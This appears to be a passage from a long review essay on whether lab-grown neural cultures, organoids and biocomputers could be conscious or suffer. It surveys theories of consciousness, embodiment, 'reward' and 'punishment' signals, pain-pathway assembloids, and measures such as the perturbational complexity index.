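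If two neurons and a hub satisfy global workspace theory, then the culture's 200,000 neurons very probably include a group that satisfies it too. This is a problem for anyone who used functionalist theories to rate the culture as low-risk. Theorists have three main ways to respond.

#### The criteria are incomplete

One response is that the small networks lack something that the theory omits. Size alone does not seem to be the missing feature. Herzog and colleagues imagine ten billion neurons in a line, each connected only to its neighbours, and there is no obvious reason to think this chain is more likely to be conscious than a chain of three. Complexity also does little to exclude small networks, at least on one well-known measure from the 1990s, because nine neurons in three loosely linked clusters can score highly on it. Adding one input from a second small group of cells can give a small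 network attention too.

A theorist can keep adding ingredients to a theory until small networks no longer count as conscious. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) argues that such additions are often arbitrary. Doerig and colleagues worry that the added ingredient may explain more about consciousness than the original theory. Adding ingredients leaves the culture's low risk rating in place but makes it less secure, since nobody can check a culture for an ingredient that nobody has identified.

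#### The criteria presuppose a background

More plausibly, these theories were never meant to be complete accounts of consciousness on their own. Most of the evidence for them comes from comparing conscious and unconscious processing in people, as in the masking experiments. The participants could already see, remember, decide and press a button, so the experiments can reveal only the extra step that makes a perception conscious in someone who has all of that. They don't show that the same step would produce consciousness in a system without those abilities, just as turning an ignition key starts a car only if the rest of the car is there.

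Herzog and colleagues similarly describe feedback and complexity as parts of a sufficient condition for consciousness, but not as sufficient on their own. On this reading, the two-neuron network doesn't meet the full condition, and neither does the culture, which has almost none of the abilities that the human volunteers already had when they came to the laboratory.

The drawback is that the theory no longer specifies how much background is necessary. If it requires a full human set of abilities, it can't usefully be applied to an octopus. If a few abilities are enough, a culture that gained a few more might qualify as conscious. Doerig and colleagues suspect that many theories face this trade-off, because a simple definition of the mechanism includes tiny networks, while a definition based on its rich human form can't be applied to anything else. They think attention schema theory may escape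 the small-network problem because modelling attention takes some complexity, but only if the model isn't defined too simply.

#### Small networks are conscious

A theorist can also accept that some small networks are conscious. Herzog and colleagues cite Lamme as willing to grant small networks an almost vanishing degree of consciousness. *Consciousness is entailed by compositional learning of new causal structures* (2023) defends a functionalist theory on which a small network with the right organisation is conscious in a simple and limited way. The theory's requirements are still fairly demanding. The system has to predict its inputs, estimate the future value of its actions and learn new ones, and it needs sensors, actuators and rewards.

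A game-playing culture arguably comes closer to meeting the conditions of this theory than those of any of the four in the table. The electrodes act as crude sensors and actuators, and the feedback after hits and misses might count as reward. The culture would probably fail the requirement to estimate future value, which no published study has shown the tissue doing.

Accepting that very small systems can be conscious also creates a problem for explaining human consciousness. A human brain contains an enormous number of small loops and hubs. If each is conscious, we need to explain why a person seems to have one stream of experience and not billions. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* also asks what distinguishes a small workspace from a large one, since workspace theory as stated doesn't explain how the size of a workspace affects the richness of the experience.

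Someone who gives a 5% chance to the view that any feedback is enough for consciousness should give a small neural culture at least a 5% chance of being conscious. But a functionalist must give the same chance to two neurons in a dish, and to a few lines of code that implement the same loop. The small-network argument therefore makes "almost certainly not conscious" too confident, but it gives a functionalist no reason to single out living cultures. Herzog and colleagues think their argument also applies to theories that appeal to biological tissue, since two living neurons are biological tissue.

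### Counting neurons

If size alone doesn't produce consciousness, it may still seem a useful rough guide. The counts are easy to compare.

| System | Neurons | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| **Fruit fly** | About 140,000 | Specialised regions connected to a body |
| **CL1 culture** | About 200,000 plated | Mostly a flat layer, without specialised regions |
| **Mining bee (*Calliopsis*)** | 234,000 | Specialised regions connected to a body |
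| **Honeybee** | Somewhat under a million | Specialised regions connected to a body |
| **Mouse** | About 68 million | Mammalian brain, including a cortex with about 14 million neurons |
| **Human** | About 86 billion | Mammalian brain with a much larger cortex |

The Czech news site iDNES.cz chose the mining bee as the closest match for a CL1 by neuron count, and noted that wiring also matters. The site also says the planned thousand-unit installation in Singapore would have 20 million neurons, but at 200,000 per unit the total would be 200 million.

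Almost nobody who has thought about it would rank a CL1 as more likely to be conscious than a fruit fly, although neuron count alone would put the CL1 slightly ahead. A fly's brain has separate regions for vision, smell, memory and steering, arranged much the same way in every fly, and it uses them to find food, court mates and avoid danger. Doerig and colleagues mention a theory by Andrew Barron and Colin Klein that ties consciousness to an integrated model of the world centred on the animal itself. Functionalists who find this theory attractive have a reason to take the possibility of consciousness in flies and bees seriously. That reason doesn't extend to a culture, because the only location it has to track is that of a simulated paddle.

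The human brain shows even more clearly that neuron count is a poor guide to consciousness. About four-fifths of our neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. Yet people who lose much of it, and even the rare people who grow up without one, are still conscious. Doerig and colleagues describe an extreme case in which millions of neurons all do the same thing, so the network behaves like one neuron.

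The functionalist case for a low rating depends on the structure that these cultures lack. Insects show how much organisation can fit into about as many cells as a CL1 contains, so the small cell count that people often cite as reassurance does not justify a low rating by itself. If somebody arranged 200,000 cultured neurons like a bee's, a functionalist would have to raise the culture's rating to match the bee's.

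### What would raise the rating

Researchers are already trying to build some of the missing structure. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* lists modular and hierarchical organisation among the properties of a network that can learn well, and acknowledges that engineered networks don't fully reproduce it. Assembloids are one attempt to get closer, as are "connectoids", in which bundles of nerve fibres link separate organoids. Researchers pursue these designs because they expect them to be more capable, so on a functionalist view the most promising route to better biocomputers is also the most likely to raise the risk of sentience.

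Joining two organoids wouldn't by itself create a global workspace. A workspace requires several regions with different functions and a hub that takes in information from one region at a time and makes it available to the rest. Researchers could test for this by sending different signals to two regions at once and checking whether only one signal then influenced regions that had received neither.

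Owen and colleagues point out that such systems are hard to find in an isolated organoid. We know which part of an adult brain handles speech because we can compare its activity with what the person says. An organoid doesn't do anything that would reveal what its regions are for, and because it has no senses, it is unclear what information a workspace could hold. A biocomputer partly avoids this problem because its designers give it inputs and use its outputs. One region might come to specialise in a camera signal and another in touch, which would make a workspace easier to detect and more likely to develop.

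Memory would also matter. The Pong cultures seemed to start learning afresh in each session. A network that retained what it learned from day to day and used it in new situations would have more of the background that theories of consciousness assume. Higher-order theorists would be particularly interested in a culture that tracked how reliable its own responses had been and acted more cautiously when they had been unreliable.

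*Why brain organoids are not conscious yet* (2024) predicts that questions about consciousness will arise as organoids learn in closed loops, interact with the outside world and fuse with tissue from other organ systems. Game-playing cultures already do the first two in a very basic way. *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* argues that it is premature to dismiss organoid consciousness on the grounds of limited complexity and lack of a body. For a functionalist, those limits are good reasons for a low risk rating now, but would stop being so as engineers overcame them.

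The quickest change could come from software, because a designer could connect tissue to an AI system that already had a workspace or a model of attention instead of waiting for the tissue to grow one. Harris, McGivern and colleagues (2026), who are critical of speculation in this field and want more attention to immediate problems, describe AI models that control interventions on neural organoids in a closed loop. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* suggests that AI could interpret a culture's signals, adjust its stimulation to suit the context and learn alongside it.

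A functionalist has to assess a hybrid of neural tissue and software as a whole. Under integrated information theory, the narrow link between the two would probably keep them separate, but it is less of an obstacle under global workspace theory because a workspace has limited capacity anyway. If the culture served as one specialised module and the software provided the broadcast, the whole system might meet criteria that neither part met alone.

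But a hybrid's rating could also be high only because of its AI. If the system worked just as well with a simple program in place of the neurons, the functionalist's concern would be about the software. The Doom demonstration has the same ambiguity, since its encoder and decoder could both learn. A functionalist has reason to worry about the neurons in particular only if the rest of the system depends on them, for example to store memories or control attention.

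## Whether closed-loop feedback could give a culture good or bad experiences

An organoid in an ordinary dish has no senses or muscles, so it cannot perceive its surroundings or act on them. Croxford and Bayne (2024), in *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*, argue that such an organoid is not a plausible candidate for consciousness. They expressly exclude tissue with sensory input and motor output, including tissue connected to a computer, from this argument, and allow that there may be a strong case for caution about it. Biocomputing supplies those inputs and outputs, along with feedback that experimenters often call reward and punishment. Someone who accepts Croxford and Bayne's argument could therefore still worry that a game-playing culture has good or bad experiences.

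### The case against disembodied organoids

Croxford and Bayne look for constraints that most theories of consciousness share rather than relying on any one theory, since none has wide support.

Under Croxford and Bayne's embodiment constraint, only a brain that has had a body, and has used it to interact with the world, has a real chance of being conscious. Some philosophers go further and hold that experience is itself an interaction between an organism and its surroundings. On that view, a brain in a vat could not have experiences. Croxford and Bayne think this view relies on a contested theory of perception and doesn't fit well with dreams and mental imagery. Their own constraint allows for dreams because it requires only that a brain has interacted with the world in the past, as every dreamer's brain has.

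They argue that even people who think consciousness happens entirely inside the head should accept this. Most brain states aren't conscious, including those in dreamless sleep and many seizures. Anyone who thinks an organoid might be conscious therefore has to explain how it could get into the right states, and the only brains known to do so developed in bodies. Genes lay down a rough plan of a brain's connections, and signals from the body and the senses then strengthen some and prune others. People born with cataracts in both eyes never see shapes properly if the cataracts are removed after the age of ten, whereas people who develop cataracts as adults see normally as soon as they are removed, even decades later. An isolated organoid has no body or senses to shape its connections in this way.

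Missing early visual experience damaged the cataract patients' sight but didn't make them unconscious, so their cases support a weaker conclusion than the one Croxford and Bayne need. Croxford and Bayne acknowledge that their argument only shifts the burden of proof. That seems fair, although every known conscious brain has also had a skull, and we wouldn't conclude that a skull is necessary for consciousness.

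Croxford and Bayne's other constraint is that only systems with representations can be conscious. Global workspace, higher-order and recurrent processing theories all treat conscious states as representations of something. But a physical pattern represents something only if some system uses it that way. Seaweed that happens to spell a word on a beach, for example, represents nothing unless somebody reads it. Croxford and Bayne think it very unlikely that anything in an isolated organoid uses its activity like this. Even if the tissue grew a copy of the cortex's map of the body, the copy wouldn't represent a body unless some system used it to do so.

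This argument needs two premises: that consciousness requires representations, and that representations require a user. Supporters of integrated information theory reject the first, and Croxford and Bayne concede that the embodiment constraint does not apply to the theory either.

### Whether a simulated paddle amounts to a body

*The Technology Opportunities and Challenges of SBI* (2023) defines embodiment broadly, as roughly the ability of an internal system to act on an external environment and be acted on by it through a closed loop. Every culture that plays a game meets this definition, as does a thermostat connected to a boiler. Croxford and Bayne's argument requires more than this, because it depends on how years of interaction affect a developing brain.

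On a more demanding reading, the signals must get their meaning from a history of interaction. Croxford and Bayne are not entirely clear about what this history must include. Their constraint requires a body and interaction with the world, but their summary of the argument requires neural states that have had to adapt to regulating a body *or* to tracking what happens in the environment. The Pong cultures did a little of the latter, since their firing adapted to its consequences.

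That history was very limited, though, since the cultures seemed to relearn the game in every 20-minute session. The food-finding cultures that Zhou and colleagues tested had matured for 60 days before their first task, so they missed the period when experience might have shaped them most. The case for a history would be stronger for a culture that received closed-loop feedback from its first week and remembered what it had learned.

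Whether the pulses mean anything to the tissue also depends on where the interpreting happens. The Pong cultures improved with a fixed decoder, so firing in their motor regions must have come to depend more usefully on the signals about the ball, which is at least a start at using one pattern as a guide to something else. In Brainoware, the voice-recognition experiment, trained software interprets the organoid's activity, which makes that activity more like the seaweed. Even if a culture did have representations, that would be little evidence that it had experiences, because Croxford and Bayne consider laptops and self-driving cars clearly representational.

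The most demanding reading requires the tissue to regulate its own survival, as an animal's brain does on Seth's account. A CL1 culture hardly does this, because the machine keeps it fed and warm regardless of how it plays. Engineers could change this by making the supply of sugar or oxygen depend on how well the tissue performed. Neurons fire differently when they run short of either, so the loop would include signals about the tissue's own condition. This would worry anyone who shares Seth's view much more than making the game harder would.

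Connecting a culture to a game weakens Croxford and Bayne's argument by removing one reason to think the culture isn't conscious, but a few minutes of steering a paddle is poor evidence of consciousness.

### Islands of awareness

Conversely, tissue could be conscious with no input or output. In *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020), Bayne, Seth and Massimini define an island of awareness as a stream of experience that no sensory signal shapes and no movement can express. (Bayne also co-wrote the 2024 argument against organoid consciousness.) If such islands exist, we couldn't safely ignore a culture just because it had been disconnected from its game.

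People can remain conscious with very little connection to the world. Patients with locked-in syndrome may be able to move only their eyes. Ketamine can block signals from the body so thoroughly that surgeons can operate, yet some patients have vivid and terrifying experiences. In extreme cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, patients can look brain-dead and later recall having been conscious. But all of these people had long histories of living in a body, so their cases don't show that consciousness can begin without any interaction with the world.

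The closest thing to a real test comes from hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy. Surgeons disconnect a damaged hemisphere from the rest of the brain but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The patient remains conscious through the other hemisphere, but nobody can question the isolated one.

*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) reports on electrical activity recorded from the scalps of ten children before and after surgery that disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large part of one in the other three. While the children were awake, their isolated cortex produced slow waves like those of deep sleep, and its balance of slow and fast activity resembled that of deep anaesthesia. Activity in the other hemisphere was typical of wakefulness. Colombo and colleagues, who include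 Bayne, Seth and Massimini, take this as provisional evidence that awareness in the isolated cortex is absent or reduced. They add that slow waves don't always mean unconsciousness, since people sometimes have experiences in deep sleep.

Brain scans seem to provide only weak evidence that isolated hemispheres are conscious. In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) studied a network of brain regions that become more active when people daydream or remember. In isolated hemispheres, activity in these regions still rose and fell together, much as it does in healthy people, though activity outside the network moved in the opposite direction less strongly than normal. The study included 26 patients, but the result for isolated hemispheres comes from only eight. Bauer and colleagues regard the network as necessary for consciousness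 but not sufficient. Colombo and colleagues point out that similar coordination can persist in coma and deep sleep, so their own evidence of a sleep-like state seems more informative.

The isolated hemisphere is a far better candidate for consciousness than a CL1 culture, because it developed inside a living child and has the layers and regions of a human cortex. Yet it seems to be asleep, which should make us more doubtful that a culture in a dish could be an island of awareness.

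An isolated cortex may be asleep because it no longer receives the signals from deeper brain regions that normally keep it awake. Bayne and colleagues suggest that electrical or chemical stimulation might replace those signals and perhaps restore some form of consciousness. Biocomputers already stimulate their tissue constantly. The pulses carry information about a ball or a smell and aren't designed to imitate the brain's arousal system, but engineers might start imitating it if they find that more wakeful tissue learns better. Stimulation could restore consciousness only if the deeper regions merely switch the cortex on and if their activity isn't itself part of what makes up an experience.

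### What "reward" and "punishment" mean

Researchers who train cultures have a practical reason to borrow the words "reward" and "punishment" from animal training. When a culture plays Pong, the words accurately describe the roles of the regular pulses after a hit and the irregular pulses after a miss. But they also suggest that the culture likes the regular pulses and dislikes the irregular ones.

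The free energy principle offers a way to take that suggestion literally, since it implies that unpredictable pulses are what the culture is organised to avoid. In 2013, Mateus Joffily and Giorgio Coricelli proposed that valence depends on how free energy changes over time:

valence = −dF/dt

On this proposal, a system feels better when its free energy (F) falls and things become more predictable, and worse when F rises. Suppose a culture has come to expect each regular pulse with a probability of 0.9, giving a surprisal of about 0.1 per pulse. If the pulses then switch to any of eight electrodes at random, each has a probability of 1/8 and the surprisal jumps to about 2.1, which the proposal implies would feel bad.

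Taken literally, though, the formula implies that the culture suffers when the random pulses start but not while they continue at the same level, because F is then high but no longer rising. Unpredictability also doesn't generally feel bad to people, who seek it out in jokes, music and sport, and predictability doesn't make a steady toothache feel better. Some kinds of surprise are dangerous to an animal because they mean that its body is drifting away from the conditions it needs. The random pulses in a CL1 aren't connected to the tissue's food or oxygen in this way, so it is hard to see why they should be bad for it, let alone feel bad.

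On the more modest reading, "reward" is engineering shorthand for whatever makes a response more likely. That is how the word works in reinforcement learning, where a reward is just a number. Suppose a program gets +1 for a hit and −1 for a miss. If the programmer adds 2 to both, a hit earns 3 and a miss earns 1. The program still does best by hitting the ball, but the "punishment" has become a positive number. More generally, adding a constant c to the reward at every step of an endless task raises the value of every option by

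c / (1 − γ)

where γ, a number below 1, sets how much future rewards count. The ranking of the options stays the same. Learning of this kind depends on one outcome being better than another by some measure, and doesn't need any outcome to be good or bad in itself.

The training signals in the pole-balancing experiment fit this reading well. They were useful corrections, and nothing in the procedure required the organoid to find them pleasant or unpleasant.

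The Pong results don't show which reading is right. Cultures that got silence after a miss didn't improve, which fits the idea that cultures given random pulses were avoiding unpredictable input, but fits equally well with the pulses simply disrupting connections, which requires no feeling.

Learning alone would not show real aversion. Animal researchers test, for example, whether an animal will give up food to avoid a shock, and whether a painkiller changes its choice. The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024), in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, expects behavioural tests to become more feasible as tissue gains inputs and outputs, but warns that a negative result may only reflect how little the tissue can do. A culture that can only move a paddle up or down has no way to show that it would give something up to avoid a stimulus.

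### Dopamine

FinalSpark's platform can use dopamine as a more biological kind of reward. Its engineers described in 2024 how they enclose dopamine in light-sensitive chemical "cages", add it to the liquid around the neurons, and release it with a flash of ultraviolet light. A user can therefore give the neurons dopamine whenever they fire in the desired way.

Giving the tissue dopamine is less like giving it a treat than dopamine's popular reputation as the brain's pleasure chemical suggests. In the brain, dopamine helps strengthen connections that have just been useful, and it has more to do with wanting things than with enjoying them. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues found that rats with almost no dopamine left would starve beside their food, yet still made the facial movements that rats make when something tastes sweet. Dopamine also helps the kidneys get rid of salt,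 so its action in a tissue isn't enough to show that the tissue feels pleasure.

The effect of dopamine depends heavily on the circuit that receives it. In a brain, most dopamine comes from cells in the midbrain, and a major target is the striatum, a deep region involved in motivation and choosing actions. A spheroid of cortical neurons has neither. Dopamine could still alter its connections, but there is little reason to think this would be pleasurable. Someone who thinks the chemistry of neurons matters to consciousness might give dopamine slightly more weight than a pattern of pulses. A functionalist would treat it like any other training signal that had the same effect on what the tissue does.

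### Pain without pain receptors

A standard CL1 culture contains no nociceptors, the sensory cells that detect damage or the threat of it. So if the culture overheats or runs short of nutrients, no pain signal reaches its neurons by the usual route.

An organoid's lack of pain receptors is only weak evidence that it can't feel pain, because the brain has none in its own tissue either, which is why surgeons can operate on it while the patient is awake. The brain produces pain, usually in response to signals from elsewhere but sometimes without them. Birch gives the example of phantom pain, which people can feel in a limb they have lost. He warns that organoids might one day develop versions of the brain's pain pathways, which could then become active unpredictably without input from a body. Other bad experiences, such as fear and grief, don't require pain receptors.

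The absence of brain structures involved in emotion is better evidence against good or bad experiences in a culture. On some theories, feelings depend on the midbrain, which a culture of cortical and hippocampal neurons lacks. Theories that place feelings in the cortex give more reason for concern about cortical tissue, as Birch notes, but their supporters usually accept that a human cortex needs a working brainstem to be conscious.

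But a missing structure rules out feelings only if nothing else can perform its function. People can lose the insula, a cortical region closely linked to emotion, on both sides of the brain and still have feelings. Insects have no midbrain like ours, but some scientists think another part of their brain has a similar function. The absence of these structures makes suffering unlikely in today's cultures, but it would be much weaker evidence against suffering in tissue engineered to perform their functions.

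Adding the right kind of cells wouldn't be enough either. On Croxford and Bayne's reading, the neuroscientist Björn Merker, who defends a midbrain theory of consciousness, thinks the midbrain matters because it combines information about the body's needs with information about the world. Midbrain tissue with no body or senses would have neither kind of information.

### Assembloids that carry pain signals

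Researchers are already building parts of the pain pathway, mainly to study chronic pain and test drugs. In *Derivation of nociceptive sensory neurons from hiPSCs with early patterning*, Plumbly, Patikas and colleagues (2022) made human nociceptors from stem cells and recorded them on microelectrode arrays, so such cells are compatible with a biocomputer's basic hardware.

Other laboratories have connected nociceptors to the spinal cord neurons that receive their signals. *Decoding Pain*, a review of laboratory pain models, describes a device in which mouse sensory neurons formed working connections with spinal cord neurons. After the researchers cut the sensory neurons' fibres, stimulation made the spinal neurons fire more, much as nerve injury can make an animal more sensitive to pain. *Modelling skeletal pain harnessing tissue engineering* describes a spinal cord organoid, grown by Ao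 and colleagues, that contained sensory neurons and responded to heat, mustard oil, insect venom and capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn.

In 2025, Sergiu Pașca's laboratory at Stanford University reported in *Nature* on a human assembloid that extended the pathway to the cortex. It joined four organoids resembling sensory nerve tissue, the spinal cord, the thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain) and the cortex. A painful chemical produced a coordinated response across the assembloid. The team also tested changes to a gene that affects pain. A change that leaves people unable to feel pain disrupted the coordination between the organoids, and one that causes people extreme pain made the organoids' activity excessively synchronised.

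This assembloid has pain receptors, so the possibility that it feels pain can't be dismissed for lack of them, and its response to the genetic changes shows that it reproduces something relevant to human pain. But a nervous system can carry pain signals without producing the feeling of pain. Under general anaesthesia, signals from a surgical wound still reach the patient's spinal cord and brain. Some people with brain damage have pain asymbolia, which means they can recognise a sensation as pain but say that it doesn't bother them. So the pathway that conveys where and how strongly something hurts is at least partly separate from whatever makes it unpleasant. The Stanford assembloid models this pathway but lacks many of the regions involved in making pain unpleasant.

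Researchers are also working on circuits for motivation. *Recreating the human brain*, a review of assembloids, describes one that joins cortical tissue to striatum-like tissue to model a circuit that regulates motivated behaviour and decision-making. If someone combined such a circuit with pain-sensing cells and dopamine-releasing neurons, and let the tissue act to stop the pain signals, it would be much harder to argue that "punishment" was only shorthand. The CL1's flat layers and FinalSpark's cortical spheroids are far from this. But an engineer who wanted tissue to learn from its mistakes would have an obvious reason to build such a system, since animals learn so well from pain.

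## Attempts to measure consciousness in organoids and cultures

Cultures and organoids cannot report what they feel, nor can the assembloid that carries pain signals, so researchers have to look for evidence of experience in the tissue's electrical activity. Only one of the measures they have used, the complexity of the tissue's response to a pulse, was designed to assess consciousness. They have also examined how closely the tissue's rhythms resemble an infant's, how near its activity is to a "critical" state, and whether its neurons fire in a repeatable order.

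### The perturbational complexity index

Adenauer Casali and colleagues introduced the perturbational complexity index (PCI) in 2013, and doctors have since tried it on unresponsive patients with severe brain injuries. A magnetic coil held against the head delivers a pulse to one spot on the cortex, and about 60 electrodes on the scalp record the response over the next 300 milliseconds. The researchers repeat this more than 150 times and average the results so random activity cancels out. They estimate where in the cortex the response occurred. Each place at each moment gets a 1 if its activity clearly exceeded the level before the pulse, and a 0 if it didn't. PCI measures how hard the resulting grid of 1s and 0s is to compress.

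In unconscious people, the response usually stays near the coil and looks much the same at every electrode, as Barrett and colleagues describe. It spreads further in conscious people and differs from place to place.

The compression method reads a string of digits from left to right and cuts it into phrases. A phrase ends as soon as it differs from every earlier stretch of the string. Here are two strings of sixteen digits, each with eight ones:

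Repetitive: 0 | 1 | 01010101010101

Varied: 0 | 1 | 10 | 001 | 0111 | 00011

In the repetitive string, every digit after the first two matches the one two places before it, so one phrase covers the rest and the total is three. The total would still be three if the string were a thousand times longer. The varied string has six phrases because new combinations keep appearing.

To get a score, researchers divide the number of phrases, c, by the number that a random grid of the same size would need. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* gives the formula, which in simpler notation is:

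PCI = c / (L · H / log₂ L)

L is the number of entries in the grid. H is the entropy of its ones and zeros, which is 1 if they are equally common and lower otherwise. The formula works only for long strings. A random grid with 6,000 entries, half of them ones, needs about 478 phrases. A response of the same size that needed 148 phrases would score 0.31, and one that alternated between ones and zeros would score less than 0.01.

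The usual threshold for consciousness on the perturbational complexity index is 0.31. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020) explain in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* that this threshold came from healthy volunteers and from brain-injured patients who could communicate. It perfectly separated dreamless sleep and three kinds of anaesthesia from wakefulness, dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia. Dreamers can't speak at the time, but they can describe the dream when woken.

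Sinitsyn and colleagues then tested 24 patients in Moscow. Of the 12 who showed slight but reliable signs of awareness, 11 scored above the threshold. So did 4 of the 11 who showed only reflexes. Those four may have been conscious without being able to show it, or their scores may have been false positives. Six months later, one of the four had begun to show signs of awareness, two had not improved, and the team did not know the outcome for the fourth.

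### A culture that passed the human threshold

*Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures* (Colombi, Nieus and colleagues, 2021) adapted PCI for flat cultures of rat neurons. The researchers used electrical pulses from the electrode array instead of a magnetic coil, and recorded spikes at 59 electrodes instead of signals from the scalp. The nine cultures spontaneously fired in slow, synchronised bursts that resemble the brain waves of deep sleep. The researchers tried to shift them into a more wake-like state with carbachol, a drug that mimics one of the chemicals that keep a brain awake.

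The drug broke up the bursts, and a measure of complexity in the cultures' spontaneous firing rose by about 130%. PCI rose by only 22%, and excluding one apparent outlier reduced the increase to a statistically insignificant 11%. Comparable treatment raises PCI by about 80% in slices of real cortex, and in people the index roughly doubles from dreamless sleep to waking. Colombi and colleagues suspect that the drug made the neurons fire more independently without making their interactions richer, and that a randomly connected network lacks the architecture for richer interactions.

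In one of the nine cultures, PCI rose from 0.22 to 0.35, a score that would put a patient above the threshold for consciousness. Colombi and colleagues warn against comparing scores from cultures with those validated in people. The human score is calculated from currents across the whole cortex, whereas theirs is calculated from spikes in a patch of cells less than two millimetres wide. The result also depends on how the researchers process the signal. When they recalculated PCI from slower voltage changes in the same cultures, the drug barely changed the average, from 0.207 to 0.214.

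More fundamentally, the threshold was meant to separate different states of a human brain, not to separate brains from things that aren't brains. Similarly, a temperature of 39°C is good evidence of illness in a person, but not in a bath of water. *State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain* (2025) also cautions that some adapted versions of PCI can't be used to infer consciousness directly.

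Nobody seems to have published a PCI score for an organoid. *'Consciousnessoids'* proposed the idea in 2021, and the kind of data needed now exists: *Electrical stimulation elicits space- and parameter-dependent spiking responses in human cortical organoids* describes pulses and responses in seven organoids. *Beyond mimicry*, a 2026 proposal, would extend PCI to organoids and computers, with a flipped bit replacing the magnetic pulse in computers. It treats high, organised complexity as "clear evidence of consciousness-related processing" if it rises with the demands of a task and predicts how well the system generalises. Both conditions concern performance, so meeting them would help to show that a system was capable, but not that it felt anything.

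### Rhythms like a preterm infant's

In 2019 Cleber Trujillo, Alysson Muotri and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, reported that cortical organoids had developed brain-like rhythms. After at least four months in culture, the organoids began to fire in synchronized bursts separated by quiet periods, according to The Transmitter's *Brain organoids show realistic neuronal firing rhythms* (2018). Brain recordings from preterm infants have a similar pattern. The team trained a program to estimate infants' ages from features of these recordings, and found that it could also roughly track how long the older organoids had been growing.

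This comparison between organoid and infant recordings is good evidence that some features of electrical activity mature on a schedule that doesn't require a body, but much weaker evidence that an organoid is like an infant's brain. The program compared a few summary features, such as the timing of bursts, and it would estimate an age for any recording because it was trained to do so. The infants' signals were also recorded through the skull from an entire brain, while the organoids' signals were recorded by electrodes next to the tissue.

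Results from later work with denser electrode arrays are more mixed. In *Functional neuronal circuitry and oscillatory dynamics in human brain organoids*, only about 16% of 224 neurons had the highly irregular firing found in living cortex, and most of the others fired more regularly. *Advances and applications of brain organoids in central nervous system disorders*, a 2025 review, still describes the activity of six-month-old organoids as resembling that of a mid-to-late-stage fetus. The neuroscientist Kenneth Kosik objects to assigning organoids a developmental age, because different genes control the timing of different parts of development, and a small piece of tissue needn't be at the same stage in every respect.

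Even if an organoid's activity perfectly matched a preterm infant's, that wouldn't settle whether the organoid is conscious, because some researchers doubt that a preterm infant's brain activity is complex enough to count as conscious, according to Scientific American's *Can Lab-Grown Brains Become Conscious?* Stanford Law School's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* reports that Muotri is among the few experts who think organoids may already be conscious in "their own way".

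### Activity near a critical point

Suppose 100 neurons fire at once, and each causes an average of 0.8 others to fire. The number of active neurons falls to 80, then 64, then about 51, and the activity soon dies out. If the average is 1.2, the number grows to 120, then 144, then about 173, and soon the whole network is firing. If the average is exactly 1, activity stays level on average. Physicists call this a critical state, and many neuroscientists think brains work near it because signals can then travel far without overwhelming other activity. Some studies also link the critical state to attention and to being awake.

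In *Critical dynamics arise during structured information presentation* (2023), Habibollahi, Kagan and colleagues looked for this state in 14 of the cultures that had played Pong. They used the branching ratio, which is the average just described, and two measures of whether large and small cascades of firing follow the same statistical pattern. By all three measures, the cultures were near the critical point during 192 sessions of play and further below it during 116 sessions of rest, when they received no information about the game.

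Cultures nearer the critical point also tended to play better, but the relationship was weak. The strongest correlation was 0.24, so the branching ratio accounted for about 6% of the variation in performance. Near-critical activity was also not enough for cultures to learn without feedback. Habibollahi and colleagues conclude that structured input produces critical activity without higher cognition. Near-critical activity in a game-playing culture is therefore unsurprising and is poor evidence of consciousness.

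Later results make criticality an even poorer marker of consciousness. Using a different measure, van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues, in *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states*, found near-critical activity in some organoids, some slices of newborn mouse brain and some flat cultures, all without a game or any other input. *Neuronal avalanche dynamics and functional connectivity elucidate information propagation in vitro* notes that cultured neurons don't always reach a critical state, and that being slightly below it may be better for a network. *Caffeine induces age-dependent increases in brain complexity and criticality during sleep* reports that caffeine moves people's brains towards criticality while they are still asleep, so the state can change for reasons that have little to do with whether someone is awake. Criticality also occurs in nonliving systems, such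 as a magnet at the temperature where it loses its magnetism.

### Neurons that fire in order

Van der Molen and colleagues tested whether neurons in an organoid fire in a consistent order. They recorded spontaneous bursts, each lasting a few hundred milliseconds, in eight human organoids. About 28% of the neurons they could distinguish fired at least twice in every burst, and these "backbone" neurons fired in much the same order each time, for hours. The others were more variable. Slices from newborn mice showed a similar mix of rigid and flexible firing, but flat cultures of mouse neurons had no such sequences.

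Sequences like these help adult brains store memories and navigate, so it is striking that they appear in tissue that has never received sensory input. Van der Molen and colleagues infer that the firing order comes from how the tissue develops, not from experience. The headline of UC Santa Cruz's *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions* (2025) describes the instructions as being for "understanding the world", which goes well beyond the evidence of a repeated firing order.

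For the question of consciousness, the finding mainly adds to the evidence that organoids have structure that flat cultures lack. It doesn't show that anything in the organoid uses the sequences, and similar sequences occur in the mouse hippocampus during deep sleep.

### Kosik against Wood in *Patterns*

Kosik, who worked on the sequence study, thinks that organoids have a framework "prepared to encode experience when it arises" but no experience to encode. In *Why brain organoids are not conscious yet* (*Patterns*, August 2024), he argues that they "fall far short" of consciousness. Their cells don't mature properly, their anatomy is distorted, and they usually lack blood vessels, so the cells at the centre often die. He finds that a present organoid wouldn't meet the criteria of any leading theory of consciousness, with the "possible, albeit dubious, exception" of integrated information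 theory. He also considers the evidence for learning in the Pong and speech-recognition experiments statistically weak.

Christopher Wood and colleagues answered him in the same journal in September 2025, in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*. Researchers value brain organoids because they develop as brains do, and brains become conscious as they develop. Heart organoids start to beat once they are mature enough. Wood and colleagues therefore think sceptics should have to supply a principle that justifies expecting brain organoids to gain one brain function after another but never consciousness. They limit the argument to organoids with several brain regions and to assembloids, so it doesn't cover the flat cultures in most CL1s.

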